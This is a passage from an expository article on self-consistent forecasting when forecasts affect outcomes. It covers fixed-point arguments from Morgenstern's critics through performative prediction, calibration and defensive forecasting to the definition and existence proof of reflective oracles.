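The second condition puts both 0 and 1 into F(1/2), because the reaction is 1 just below the threshold and 0 just above it. Convexity then adds every value between them, which amounts to letting the box randomise. If the box could print either digit at the tie but couldn't randomise between them, F(1/2) would contain only 0 and 1, and F would have no fixed point.

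Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the right probability is among those the box may use, but not that the box uses it. In the example where policy makers impose social distancing when the forecast exceeds 1/2, those who are indifferent at exactly 1/2 might as well decide by tossing a weighted coin, but they have no reason to choose the weighting that makes the forecast correct. The proof that reflective oracles exist uses the same theorem, but there the oracle does the randomising.

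A box with imperfect sensors randomises even if nobody designed it to. Suppose the strict contrarian misreads the display by up to 0.01 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. Its reaction function then falls in a steep straight line from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51. The line passes through 0.5 at p = 0.5, so 0.5 is a self-consistent forecast. A strict contrarian has no self-consistent forecast only if it reads the display exactly, which a digital device can easily do but a crowd of people is much less likely to manage.

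### Morgenstern's critics

Morgenstern thought the trouble with economic forecasts was fundamental to predicting the social world and did not affect forecasts of natural events. The problem is easiest to understand as a regress. A forecaster who expects the public to react will adjust the forecast, but the public will react to the adjusted forecast, which calls for another adjustment, and so on forever.

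Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, replied that the forecaster can avoid the regress by solving an equation. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model of a commodity market, as described by Palacio-Vera in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), suppliers base their price expectations on a published forecast P, and the resulting price is R(P). If R is continuous and bounded, there is a forecast P\* with R(P\*) = P\*. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private prediction, and that if this is possible, a correct public prediction is possible too.

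Simon's case was an election. A published poll can have a bandwagon effect, which attracts voters to the candidate who is ahead, or an underdog effect, which attracts them to the one who is behind. Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if the published forecast were 50%, and each further point in the forecast adds half a point to the result. A pollster who publishes 52% will see the candidate get 53%. The self-consistent forecast is 54%. If each further point instead costs the candidate half a point, publishing 52% leads to a result of 51%, and the self-consistent forecast is about 51.3%. (These are shares of the vote and not probabilities, but the mathematics is the same.)

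To find the right number, the pollster has to know how strongly voters react. If half the bandwagon voters in the example ignore polls, each extra point in the published forecast adds only a quarter of a point to the result, and publishing 54% leads to a result of 53%. The commodity forecaster likewise must know every equation in the model, including how far suppliers believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that these requirements are stringent, so a correct forecast may exist without any forecaster ever knowing it.

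Palacio-Vera's own model drops the assumption that forecasters know how much people believe them. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. It also contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after each mistake. If a significant share of the group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because people learn from the announcement what to expect of each other.

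The continuity that Grunberg and Modigliani assumed can fail in more detailed models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied an economy in which people trade under uncertainty. His main result is that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Can Brouwer's theorem apply to voters?

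The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon was wrong to treat votes, which come in whole numbers, as a continuous quantity, and that mathematics alone can't establish what is possible in an election. He also called the proof redundant, because everybody already knew from experience that published election forecasts sometimes come true. Aubert was suspicious of mathematical models in general. In the introduction to a 1984 paper, reproduced in MacTutor's *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, he attributed their popularity partly to the prestige of mathematics.

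*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) also objected that Simon's proof relies mostly on a kind of informal sociology rather than on mathematics. Simon replied in the same journal that year and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The dispute then reached the newspapers. The economist Steven Durlauf, reviewing a book by John Barrow, wrote that Barrow's criticism of Simon missed the point about self-consistent prediction. Barrow's letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, *In short* (1998), insisted that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

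Taken literally, the objection is correct. Suppose the electorate is one person, who votes for candidate A exactly when the forecast gives A no votes. Then no forecast of A's vote count is right, by the diagonal argument. But in a larger electorate the unavoidable error can be relatively small. Suppose each of a million voters abandons A once A's forecast share passes a threshold that no other voter shares. Each switch lowers A's result by only one vote, so some forecast is correct to within a single vote. If 100,000 people all switch at exactly 50%, the best available forecast may be wrong by as much as 50,000 votes. The number of voters therefore matters less than how many of them switch at the same point, and the strict contrarian is the extreme case in which they all do.

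If raising the forecast never lowers the result, as in a pure bandwagon effect, a self-consistent forecast exists even without continuity. We can find one by starting with a forecast of zero votes and repeatedly using the result as the next forecast. The forecast never falls and can't exceed the number of voters, so it must eventually stop changing, at which point it is correct. This argument works for whole numbers and is a simple case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes using that theorem instead of Brouwer's as trading continuity for monotonicity.

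The objection about whole numbers is also weaker if we forecast a probability or an expected vote share. Even one voter can have a continuous reaction function, if the voter's probability of choosing A changes gradually with the forecast. The mild contrarian, a single box with two possible outputs, behaves like this. Part of the criticism still stands, because Brouwer's theorem assumes that people's reactions are continuous, which is an empirical claim the theorem can't establish.

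### Repeated correction

A forecaster who doesn't know f might try to find the fixed point by trial and error: announce p, observe how often the event happens, announce that frequency next time, and repeat. The philosopher Roger Buck thought Grunberg and Modigliani had this procedure in mind, and in 1963 he argued that correct public prediction is possible provided that the sequence of corrected forecasts converges. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood their theorem, which is about whether a correct forecast exists. A correct forecast can exist even if trial and error never reaches it. For example, the mild contrarian's self-consistent forecast is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.9 will go to 0.1, back to 0.9, and so on without end.

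The table shows repeated correction for three boxes. The last is the strict contrarian that misreads its display by up to 0.01, and the forecaster starts only 0.001 from the correct answer.

| Corrections made | f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p | f(p) = 1 − p | Strict contrarian with reading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.501 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.100 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.900 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.100 | 0 |
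| 4 | 0.606 | 0.900 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.536 | 0.100 | 0 |

The difference lies in the slope of f. In the first column the slope is −0.6, so each correction multiplies the distance from 0.5625 by 0.6 and moves the forecast to the other side. After ten corrections the error is about 0.002. More generally, suppose the slope always lies between −L and L for some L below 1. Then for a fixed point p\*,

|f(p) − p\*| = |f(p) − f(p\*)| ≤ L |p − p\*|,

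so every correction shrinks the error by at least the factor L. There can also be only one fixed point, since two of them would have to be closer together than they are. This is a case of Banach's fixed-point theorem. When the slope is −1, as for the mild contrarian, the error never shrinks. The strict contrarian with reading errors has a slope of −50 near its fixed point, so a tiny error grows until the forecast swings between 0 and 1.

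A slope above 1 also drives forecasts away from a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with slopes of 0.4, about 1.2 and 0.64. A forecaster who starts slightly below 0.6 therefore drifts down to 0.1, and one who starts slightly above it drifts up to 0.9. Repeated correction would never lead to 0.6, though it is just as self-consistent as the other two.

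In 1964 the economist Kurt Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to markets that take time to settle, using the "cobweb" model of farm prices, in which prices swing up and down over successive seasons. According to Palacio-Vera, he found that with a perfect public forecast the swings die away and the price approaches equilibrium, if certain stability conditions hold, but that with an imperfect forecast the price never reaches equilibrium.

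A forecaster can often avoid oscillation by moving only part of the way towards the observed frequency. With the mild contrarian, moving a quarter of the way each time takes the forecast from 0.9 to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55, halving the error at every step. A forecaster who can evaluate a continuous f exactly has a simpler method, which is to start with the interval from 0 to 1 and test its midpoint. If reporting the midpoint makes the event's probability higher than the report, there is a fixed point above the midpoint. Otherwise there is one at or below it. The forecaster then repeats the test on the half that contains the fixed point, and twenty halvings locate it to within a millionth.

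Forecasts over many outcomes are harder to find, because no midpoint rules out half of the possibilities. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that a method limited to evaluating the function at chosen points may need a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Brouwer's theorem still guarantees that a fixed point exists, but finding one could take impractically long.

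### Retraining a model

Machine-learning engineers do something similar to repeated correction when they retrain a model on recent data. If the model's predictions affect people's behaviour, the new data partly reflect the old model. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, who founded the study of performative prediction, proved a theorem about when repeated retraining settles down. The model has adjustable parameters θ, a loss measures how badly it fits each data point, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that result from deploying it. In each round, engineers deploy the current model, collect data, and choose the parameters that minimise the average loss on those data.

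As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the theorem, it has three conditions:

- The loss is *strongly convex* in the parameters, with constant γ. It curves upwards like a bowl, and γ measures the least curvature.
- The loss is *smooth* in the data, with constant β. If a data point changes by some amount, the gradient of the loss changes by at most β times that amount.
- The data are not too *sensitive* to the model. If the parameters change by some amount, the distribution of the data shifts by at most ε times that amount, where ε is less than γ/β.

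Repeated retraining then converges to a single stable model, and after k rounds the distance from it is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the initial distance. The proof shows that each round of retraining shrinks distances by the factor εβ/γ and then applies Banach's theorem.

For the box, let the model be one number θ, the forecast shown on the display, and let the loss be ½(θ − y)², where y is the digit printed. The best θ for a given set of data is the observed frequency of 1s, so retraining is the same as repeated correction. Here γ and β are both 1, and ε is the largest absolute slope of f, so the condition ε < γ/β requires the slopes of f to lie between −1 and 1. For f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, the error shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each round, as in the table. For the mild contrarian, ε equals γ/β, and retraining oscillates.

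Perdomo and his colleagues also showed that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any one of the three conditions is removed. Convexity without a minimum curvature is not enough. The model that retraining converges to is only *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. A different model might produce different data and fit them much better, but the data collected under the stable model wouldn't show this.

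### Finding forecasts without continuity

The sensitivity condition excludes any reaction with a threshold. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities are below a fixed cutoff, so a tiny change in the forecast can abruptly change a student's prospects. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Juan Carlos Perdomo shows how to find forecasts in such cases. The outcome must be bounded but can depend on the forecast in any way. The method also assumes that forecasts don't influence the features the predictor uses, such as a student's age and past grades.

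To do this he replaces f(p) = p with a weaker requirement, that the predictor pass every test in a chosen collection. Each test is a function c(x, p) that gives a weight to every combination of features x and forecast p. The predictor passes if the weighted average error, the average of c(x, p)(y − p), is close to zero. If the weight is always 1, passing means only that the average forecast is close to the average outcome. If only students from one school get any weight, passing means that the forecasts are about right on average for that school. The more tests a predictor must pass, the closer it must come to being right about each individual case.

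The procedure runs for n rounds. In each round, a learning algorithm publishes a forecasting rule, the rule makes a forecast about one new case, the outcome reacts to the forecast, and the algorithm updates its rule. The final predictor picks one of the n resulting rules at random for each forecast. This works because Perdomo uses learning algorithms whose average errors stay small even against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so the errors also stay small when a population reacts to the forecasts.

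Perdomo gives an explicit bound on the error for a finite collection of tests whose weights change continuously with the forecast. With ten tests and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.012 at 95% confidence. Halving it requires four times as many rounds. The computing time grows with the square of the number of rounds, so the method is efficient in the theoretical sense of running in polynomial time.

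However, the predictor must randomise, and its individual reports can still be wrong. Suppose it reports 0.5 or 0.499 to the strict contrarian, each half the time. The box prints 0 after every 0.5 and 1 after every 0.499. The average outcome is 0.5 and the average report is 0.4995, so the predictor is almost exactly right on average. A test with continuous weights gives the two reports nearly equal weight, so the errors nearly cancel there too. But anyone who knows how the box works and sees a particular report can tell that it is off by about 0.5.

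Even a forecast that is right on average may be almost useless. Perdomo's example is an event with f(p) = p + 0.01 for reports up to 0.5 and f(p) = p − 0.01 for reports above it. It has no fixed point, since every report is off by 0.01. A predictor that alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test almost perfectly. By Perdomo's results, it is also nearly performatively stable. But its reports are always about 0.5, so its average squared error is about 0.25, close to the worst any report could produce. If the predictor announced 0 every time, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the average squared error would be 0.01.

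## Calibration against a process that reads every forecast

A single probability forecast is hard to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been right. A long record is more informative. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the forecasts match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days given a 20% forecast, and so on. The table shows a record of 100 days.

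| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Frequency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The *calibration score* is the average size of the error, weighted by the number of days each forecast was used. Here it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. A perfectly calibrated record scores 0.

Calibration lets people use forecasts without studying the forecaster. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give the example of a traveller in a strange city who wants an umbrella only if the chance of rain is above 70%. If the local forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can compare them directly with that threshold. They also describe a large online retailer whose old sales model was badly calibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to buy more than it suggested. When the company installed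 a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team stopped making that adjustment.

### A sequence that defeats every deterministic forecaster

Suppose the strict contrarian box reads a new forecast and prints a digit every day, forever. In 1985, the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid used sequences like this to show that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. In Dawid's version, nature (the literature's term for whatever produces the outcomes) outputs 1 exactly when the day's forecast is below 1/2.

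Let x be any number the forecaster has announced. If x is below 1/2, every day with that forecast ended in a 1, so the frequency of 1s is 1 and the error is 1 − x, which is more than 1/2. If x is 1/2 or above, every such day ended in a 0, so the size of the error is x, which is at least 1/2. Every row of the forecaster's table therefore has an error of at least 1/2, and the calibration score can never fall below 1/2. No forecaster can do better than one who announces 1/2 every day. A long record doesn't help, because the process repeats the diagonal argument each day.

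### Randomised forecasts

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treated forecasting as a game against nature and showed that the forecaster can win only by randomising. For every ε above 0, there is a randomised forecasting procedure whose expected calibration score is at most ε in the long run, whatever sequence nature produces.

The theorem requires nature to choose today's outcome without seeing which announcement the forecaster has drawn. Nature may know the forecasting procedure and every past forecast and outcome, and so the probability of each possible announcement today. If it also sees the draw, the counting argument applies again, because that argument uses only the numbers announced and not how the forecaster chose them. Randomising therefore helps against a box that has the forecaster's program only if the box has no access to the coin flips or the display.

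One proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem. If the forecaster knew nature's probability of rain each morning, it could announce it, rounded to the nearest allowed forecast, and be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem concerns finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It implies that if a player can secure some result when they know the opponent's probabilities, they can also secure it without knowing them, by randomising suitably.

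Foster and Hart give a simple procedure for this when events are yes-or-no. The forecaster uses only the numbers 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1 and keeps a table of errors like the one above. If some forecast has an error of exactly zero, the forecaster announces that forecast. Otherwise the error at 0 must be positive and the error at 1 must be negative, so the error changes from positive to negative between some two neighbouring forecasts. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors.

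For example, let N be 10, and suppose it has rained on 46% of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and on 48% of the days with a forecast of 0.5. The errors are +0.06 and −0.02, so the forecaster announces 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4. Rain makes the record worse if the announcement was 0.4, because it has already rained too often on those days, and better if it was 0.5. A dry day does the reverse. To a first approximation, the damage is proportional to the old error times the new one (the outcome minus the forecast). The average of this product is

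¼ × 0.06 × 0.6 − ¾ × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0015

if it rains, and it is also 0.0015 if it doesn't. Nature's choice makes no difference. If the forecaster had simply announced 0.4, rain would have made the product 0.036.

The remaining 0.0015 comes from the gap between 0.4 and 0.5, so a finer grid reduces it. Foster and Hart prove that the expected calibration score is at most 1/(2N) in the long run, which is 0.05 here. No procedure on the same grid can guarantee less, because if it rains at random on one day in twenty, every available forecast is off by at least 0.05.

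### Continuous tests and defensive forecasting

The other solution keeps the forecasts deterministic and lets nature read them, but makes the test less sharp. The calibration score treats 0.499 and 0.5 as unrelated forecasts. In 2004 Sham Kakade and Dean Foster proposed *weak calibration*, which groups nearby forecasts together. Its tests are like those in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, but the weight w(p) depends only on the forecast p and must change continuously with it. The forecaster passes if the average of

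w(p)(y − p)

over all days so far tends to zero, where y is the day's outcome. For example, w might be 1 at p = 0.5 and fall steadily to 0 at 0.4 and 0.6. *Smooth calibration* is closely related and limits how steep w may be, so that a single bound can cover all the tests at once. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe a deterministic method whose average error on the worst such test shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T days. Foster and Hart call forecasts of this kind "leaky", because they remain calibrated in the weaker sense even if nature waits to see each one.

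Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), obtain such forecasts from a betting game with a third player, a sceptic who tries to make money from the forecaster's mistakes. Each day has three steps:

1. The sceptic announces a continuous function S. If the forecast turns out to be p, the sceptic will buy S(p) tickets at a price of p each, and each ticket pays 1 if the outcome is 1. A negative S(p) means selling tickets.
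2. The forecaster announces p.
3. Nature announces the outcome y, and the sceptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p).

If it rains on half of the days with a forecast of 0.3, for instance, a sceptic who buys tickets on those days will grow rich. But Vovk and colleagues proved that the forecaster can prevent the sceptic's capital from growing, whether or not it rains. Let S(p) be the number of tickets the sceptic buys when the forecast is p, with negative numbers for sales. If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster announces that p, and the sceptic doesn't bet. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1, and the sceptic can't profit from tickets that cost 1. If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0, and the sceptic sells tickets for nothing. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous S must fall under one of these cases.

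To be calibrated, the forecaster imagines a sceptic who bets that past errors will be repeated. Suppose the forecasts so far are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the outcomes are y₁, y₂ and so on. A simple choice is

S(p) = Σ (1 − |p − pᵢ|)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

which gives more weight to errors made at forecasts close to p. (Vovk and colleagues use a bell-shaped weight, but straight lines make the arithmetic easier.) Let the opponent be the strict contrarian. On day 1 there are no past errors, so any forecast will do, and the forecaster announces 0.5. The box prints 0. S is now negative everywhere, so the forecaster announces 0 on day 2, and the box prints 1. On day 3, S is zero at 0.5, and the box prints 0 again.

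On day 4 the past errors are −0.5 at 0.5 (twice) and +1 at 0. For p up to 0.5, this gives

S(p) = −2 × 0.5 × (0.5 + p) + (1 − p) = 0.5 − 2p,

which is zero at p = 0.25. The forecaster announces 0.25 and the box prints 1, but the sceptic has no money on it. Continuing in this way gives the following record.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.583 | 0.358 | 0.540 | 0.403 | 0.532 |
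| Box prints | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts must approach 0.5 from both sides. Every forecast below 0.45 is wrong by more than 0.55, so to pass a test that gives weight only to such forecasts, the forecaster must make them very rarely. Each forecast is still off by about a half, and the ordinary calibration score is still at least 1/2. But as Vovk and colleagues point out, an observer who can read the forecasts only to finite precision can't detect the miscalibration, because forecasts just below 0.5 and just above it look the same.

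They also tried their method, with its bell-shaped weights, on 1,000 random bits. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which are close to the proportion of ones so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The method's forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, its forecasts rose but lingered around 0.5.

According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Leonid Levin essentially introduced the idea before it had its name. Kakade and Foster later rediscovered it, as did Takemura's group. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, also relies on continuous bets. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that a predictor using a reflective oracle has a calibration property on every sequence.

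### Smoothing the threshold

For a single forecast, the solution was to make the box's reaction random or continuous at its threshold. For a series of forecasts, the box can keep its sharp threshold if either the forecaster randomises between neighbouring numbers or the tests are continuous, so that they don't distinguish between numbers that are very close.

Kakade and Foster showed how to get from continuous tests to ordinary calibration with very little randomness. In Perdomo and Recht's simplified version, the forecaster computes a defensive forecast, such as 0.89, and rounds it at random to a neighbouring multiple of 0.05. It should publish 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, so the average is still 0.89. (Perdomo and Recht print these two probabilities the wrong way round, but their proof uses the right ones.) Nature may know the 0.89, but not the result of the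 rounding. The probability of publishing 0.90 changes continuously with the underlying forecast, so a sharp test that counts only the days with a published forecast of exactly 0.90 is, on average, a continuous test of the underlying forecasts. Defensive forecasting can pass such a test.

With more than two possible outcomes, Foster and Hart use the minimax theorem for randomised forecasts but need a fixed-point theorem derived from Brouwer's for deterministic ones, so a deterministic forecaster may have to find a new fixed point every day. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) reports Hazan and Kakade's result that this is hard, because anyone who could do it could also find approximate Nash equilibria of games (combinations of strategies from which no player gains much by deviating alone). For yes-or-no events, repeatedly halving an interval is enough.

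### Calibrated forecasts that say nothing

If a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can always be calibrated, calibration can't be good evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate the problem with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster announces 100% and 0% on alternate days, and another announces 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the average squared error, (p − y)², is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, and only the first helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella.

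Some weaker guarantees are even easier to satisfy without knowing anything about what will happen next. A forecaster can match the overall frequency of rain by announcing 1 after a rainy day and 0 after a dry one. Over T days, the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by at most 1/T. In a more extreme example from Perdomo and Recht, the forecaster must name a value each day so that the outcome is at or below it 90% of the time. The forecaster can do this without looking at any data by naming the highest possible value on nine days out of ten and the lowest on the tenth.

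One reply is to add tests, which Vovk and colleagues do by letting the weights depend on what the forecaster knew that day as well as on the forecast. If the forecaster knows yesterday's weather, a test can count only the days after a dry day, and on those days "50% every day" is wrong by 0.5. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues prove in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* that a version of their method has good resolution as well as calibration, with no assumptions about the data. Good resolution means, roughly, that the forecasts are also right on average among days with similar information.

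Perdomo and Recht accept that calibration means little beyond giving forecasters and their audience a common language, but they reply that defensive forecasting can also guarantee accuracy relative to a chosen baseline. If N experts make forecasts each day, a defensive forecaster who sees them can keep its total squared error at most (ln N)/2 above the best expert's, however long the series. With ten experts, this is about 1.15. Suppose one of them always predicts the opposite of yesterday's weather, and rainy and dry days alternate for 1,000 days. That expert's total squared error is close to zero, and the forecaster's is at most about 1.15 higher, whereas announcing 50% every day would give a total of 250. The forecaster can also satisfy many such guarantees at once, including calibration, by combining the bets behind them.

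The guarantee is only as good as the experts, so if they all predict badly, the forecaster may too. Perdomo and Recht stress that no algorithm can ensure that the future will resemble the past. The same limit seems to apply to defensive forecasting in general, which ensures that the forecaster makes good use of the patterns someone thought to include but doesn't discover which patterns matter.

Against the strict contrarian, forecasting close to 1/2 every day is nearly the best a forecaster can do. Every forecast misses by at least 1/2, so the squared error is at least 0.25 each day, and announcing exactly 1/2 achieves this minimum. Against other reactions, a forecast near 1/2 can be almost useless, as Perdomo's example shows. An expert who saw the day's forecast before giving an opinion could predict the strict contrarian perfectly, and no forecaster whose number the box reads could match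 that accuracy. Perdomo and Recht extend their guarantee to experts who see the forecast, whom Vovk calls "second-guessing" experts. But their method requires the experts' opinions to change continuously with the forecast, and this expert's opinion jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2.

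## Reflective oracles: definition and proof of existence

A calibrated forecaster is right on average over many days, but each of its forecasts about the strict contrarian is still off by at least 1/2. A *reflective oracle* gives correct information about single events, including the output of a program that asks the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. The oracle answers only whether a probability is above or below a given threshold, and if the probability equals the threshold, it may answer at random.

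Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, credits reflective oracles to Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, who developed them from Paul Christiano's ideas. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano published the definition in 2015, with a proof that such oracles exist.

### The definition

The machines in the definition by Fallenstein and colleagues are programs that can flip coins and call an oracle O, which answers 0 or 1. A *query* is a pair (M, p), where M is a machine that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The query asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

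- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, both answers are acceptable, and the oracle may choose between them at random with any weighting.

If a machine flips a coin and returns 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle answers 1 at every threshold below 0.7 and 0 at every threshold above it. Another program can therefore find the probability by repeated halving. It queries the oracle at 1/2 and gets 1, then at 3/4 and gets 0, then at 5/8 and gets 1, and so on.

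Calls to the oracle are independent random events, even if they repeat the same query. The oracle's probabilities of answering 1 to each query therefore describe its behaviour completely.

An oracle for the halting problem answers questions only about ordinary programs, but here M may call O. The oracle's answers can therefore affect the probability that M returns 1, and the correct answers depend on that probability. Because of this circularity, it isn't obvious that any oracle can meet the two conditions for all machines at once.

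### Two machines that ask about themselves

The strict contrarian becomes a one-line program. Let M be the machine that obtains its own text, puts the query (M, 1/2) to the oracle and returns the opposite of the answer:

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2).

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 1. Then x would be 1 and M would never return 1, a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0 and M would always return 1, also a contradiction. So 1 − x = 1/2. The oracle and M each give 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both of the oracle's answers are acceptable because M's probability of returning 1 is exactly at the threshold. Leike points out that every reflective oracle must treat this machine the same way.

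The strict contrarian box read an exact number and did not have to randomize at the tie. The program M instead receives only a single 0 or 1 from the oracle, which supplies the randomness.

A fair coin isn't always the right one. Suppose a machine puts the query (M, 1/2) to the oracle, then returns 1 with probability 0.3 if the answer is 1, and with probability 0.9 if the answer is 0. Its overall probability of returning 1 is

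0.3x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9 − 0.6x.

An oracle that always answered 1 would be wrong, because the machine would then return 1 with probability 0.3, which is below 1/2. Always answering 0 would also be wrong, because that probability would be 0.9. So the oracle must randomise, which it may do only if the machine returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Solving 0.9 − 0.6x = 1/2 gives x = 2/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1.

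The result depends on the threshold in the query:

| Threshold in the query | Oracle answers 1 with probability | Machine returns 1 with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 5/6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the programmer chooses any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, the machine's probability equals that threshold. The weaker contrarian box, with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, has the same extremes of 0.3 and 0.9, but its only self-consistent forecast is 0.5625. This is because the box responds to the exact value of the forecast, while the machine responds only to one yes-or-no answer about it.

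### The existence proof

We can handle a single machine by solving an equation. But a reflective oracle must answer correctly about infinitely many machines, many of which query the oracle about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by treating all the equations together as one fixed-point problem.

The proof counts the contents of a machine's tapes and its internal state as part of the machine. If we run M for one step, the result is then another machine, N. There are two kinds of unknowns:

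- query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p).
- eval(M) is the probability that M returns 1.

The proof treats eval as a separate unknown, even though the oracle's answers already determine what each machine does, because a machine's behaviour can change abruptly when the answers change slightly. Suppose a machine repeats a query until it gets a 1, and then returns 1. If the oracle answers 1 once in a million calls on average, the machine is certain to return 1 eventually. If the oracle never answers 1, the machine runs forever. Its probability of returning 1 therefore jumps from 1 to 0, and fixed-point theorems fail for functions that jump. The proof avoids this problem by requiring eval only to be consistent from one step of a computation to the next.

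Choosing a value for every unknown gives an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. There are countably many programs and rational numbers, so the list has countably many entries and is a point in a cube with infinitely many dimensions. The cube is convex, since any weighted average of two such lists is another such list. By Tychonoff's theorem it is also compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of points has a subsequence that converges in each entry.

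Next, the proof defines an update rule, which assigns to each point (query, eval) a set of permitted new points (query′, eval′). The rule for query′ copies the definition of a reflective oracle. The value of query′(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is greater than p, and 0 if eval(M) is less than p. If they are equal, it may be anything from 0 to 1. The rule for eval′(M) depends on M's next step:

- If M performs an ordinary computation and becomes N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
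- If M flips a coin, becoming N with probability r and N′ otherwise, then eval′(M) = r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′).
- If M puts the query (K, p) to the oracle, becoming N after a 1 and N′ after a 0, then eval′(M) = x·eval(N) + (1 − x)·eval(N′), where x is query(K, p).
- If M halts with output 0 or 1, eval′(M) is that output. If it halts with any other output, eval′(M) may be anything from 0 to 1.

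If we skip the steps in which the program that returns 1 − O(M, 1/2) obtains its own text, only two unknowns matter, x = query(M, 1/2) and y = eval(M). Each update sets the new y to 1 − x. The new x is 1 if y is above 1/2, 0 if y is below 1/2, and any value from 0 to 1 if y = 1/2. Starting from (x, y) = (1, 1), the updates go through (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) and return to (1, 1), so they never settle. But x = y = 1/2 is a fixed point, because (1/2, 1/2) is one of its own permitted updates.

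The proof uses Kakutani's theorem to show that the whole system has a fixed point. Each entry of a permitted update is either a definite number or can take any value from 0 to 1, so the set of permitted updates is nonempty, closed and convex, as the theorem requires.

The other condition is that the graph is closed, meaning that if a sequence of points and their permitted updates both converge, the limit of the updates is a permitted update of the limit point. This holds for eval′ because its rules contain only sums and products of a few entries. For query′, if eval(M) is greater than p at the limit point, it is also greater than p at every point late enough in the sequence. So query′(M, p) is 1 for those points, and its limit is 1, as the rule requires. The same argument works if eval(M) is less than p. If they are equal at the limit, the rule allows any value. This step would fail if the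 definition required a particular answer at equality.

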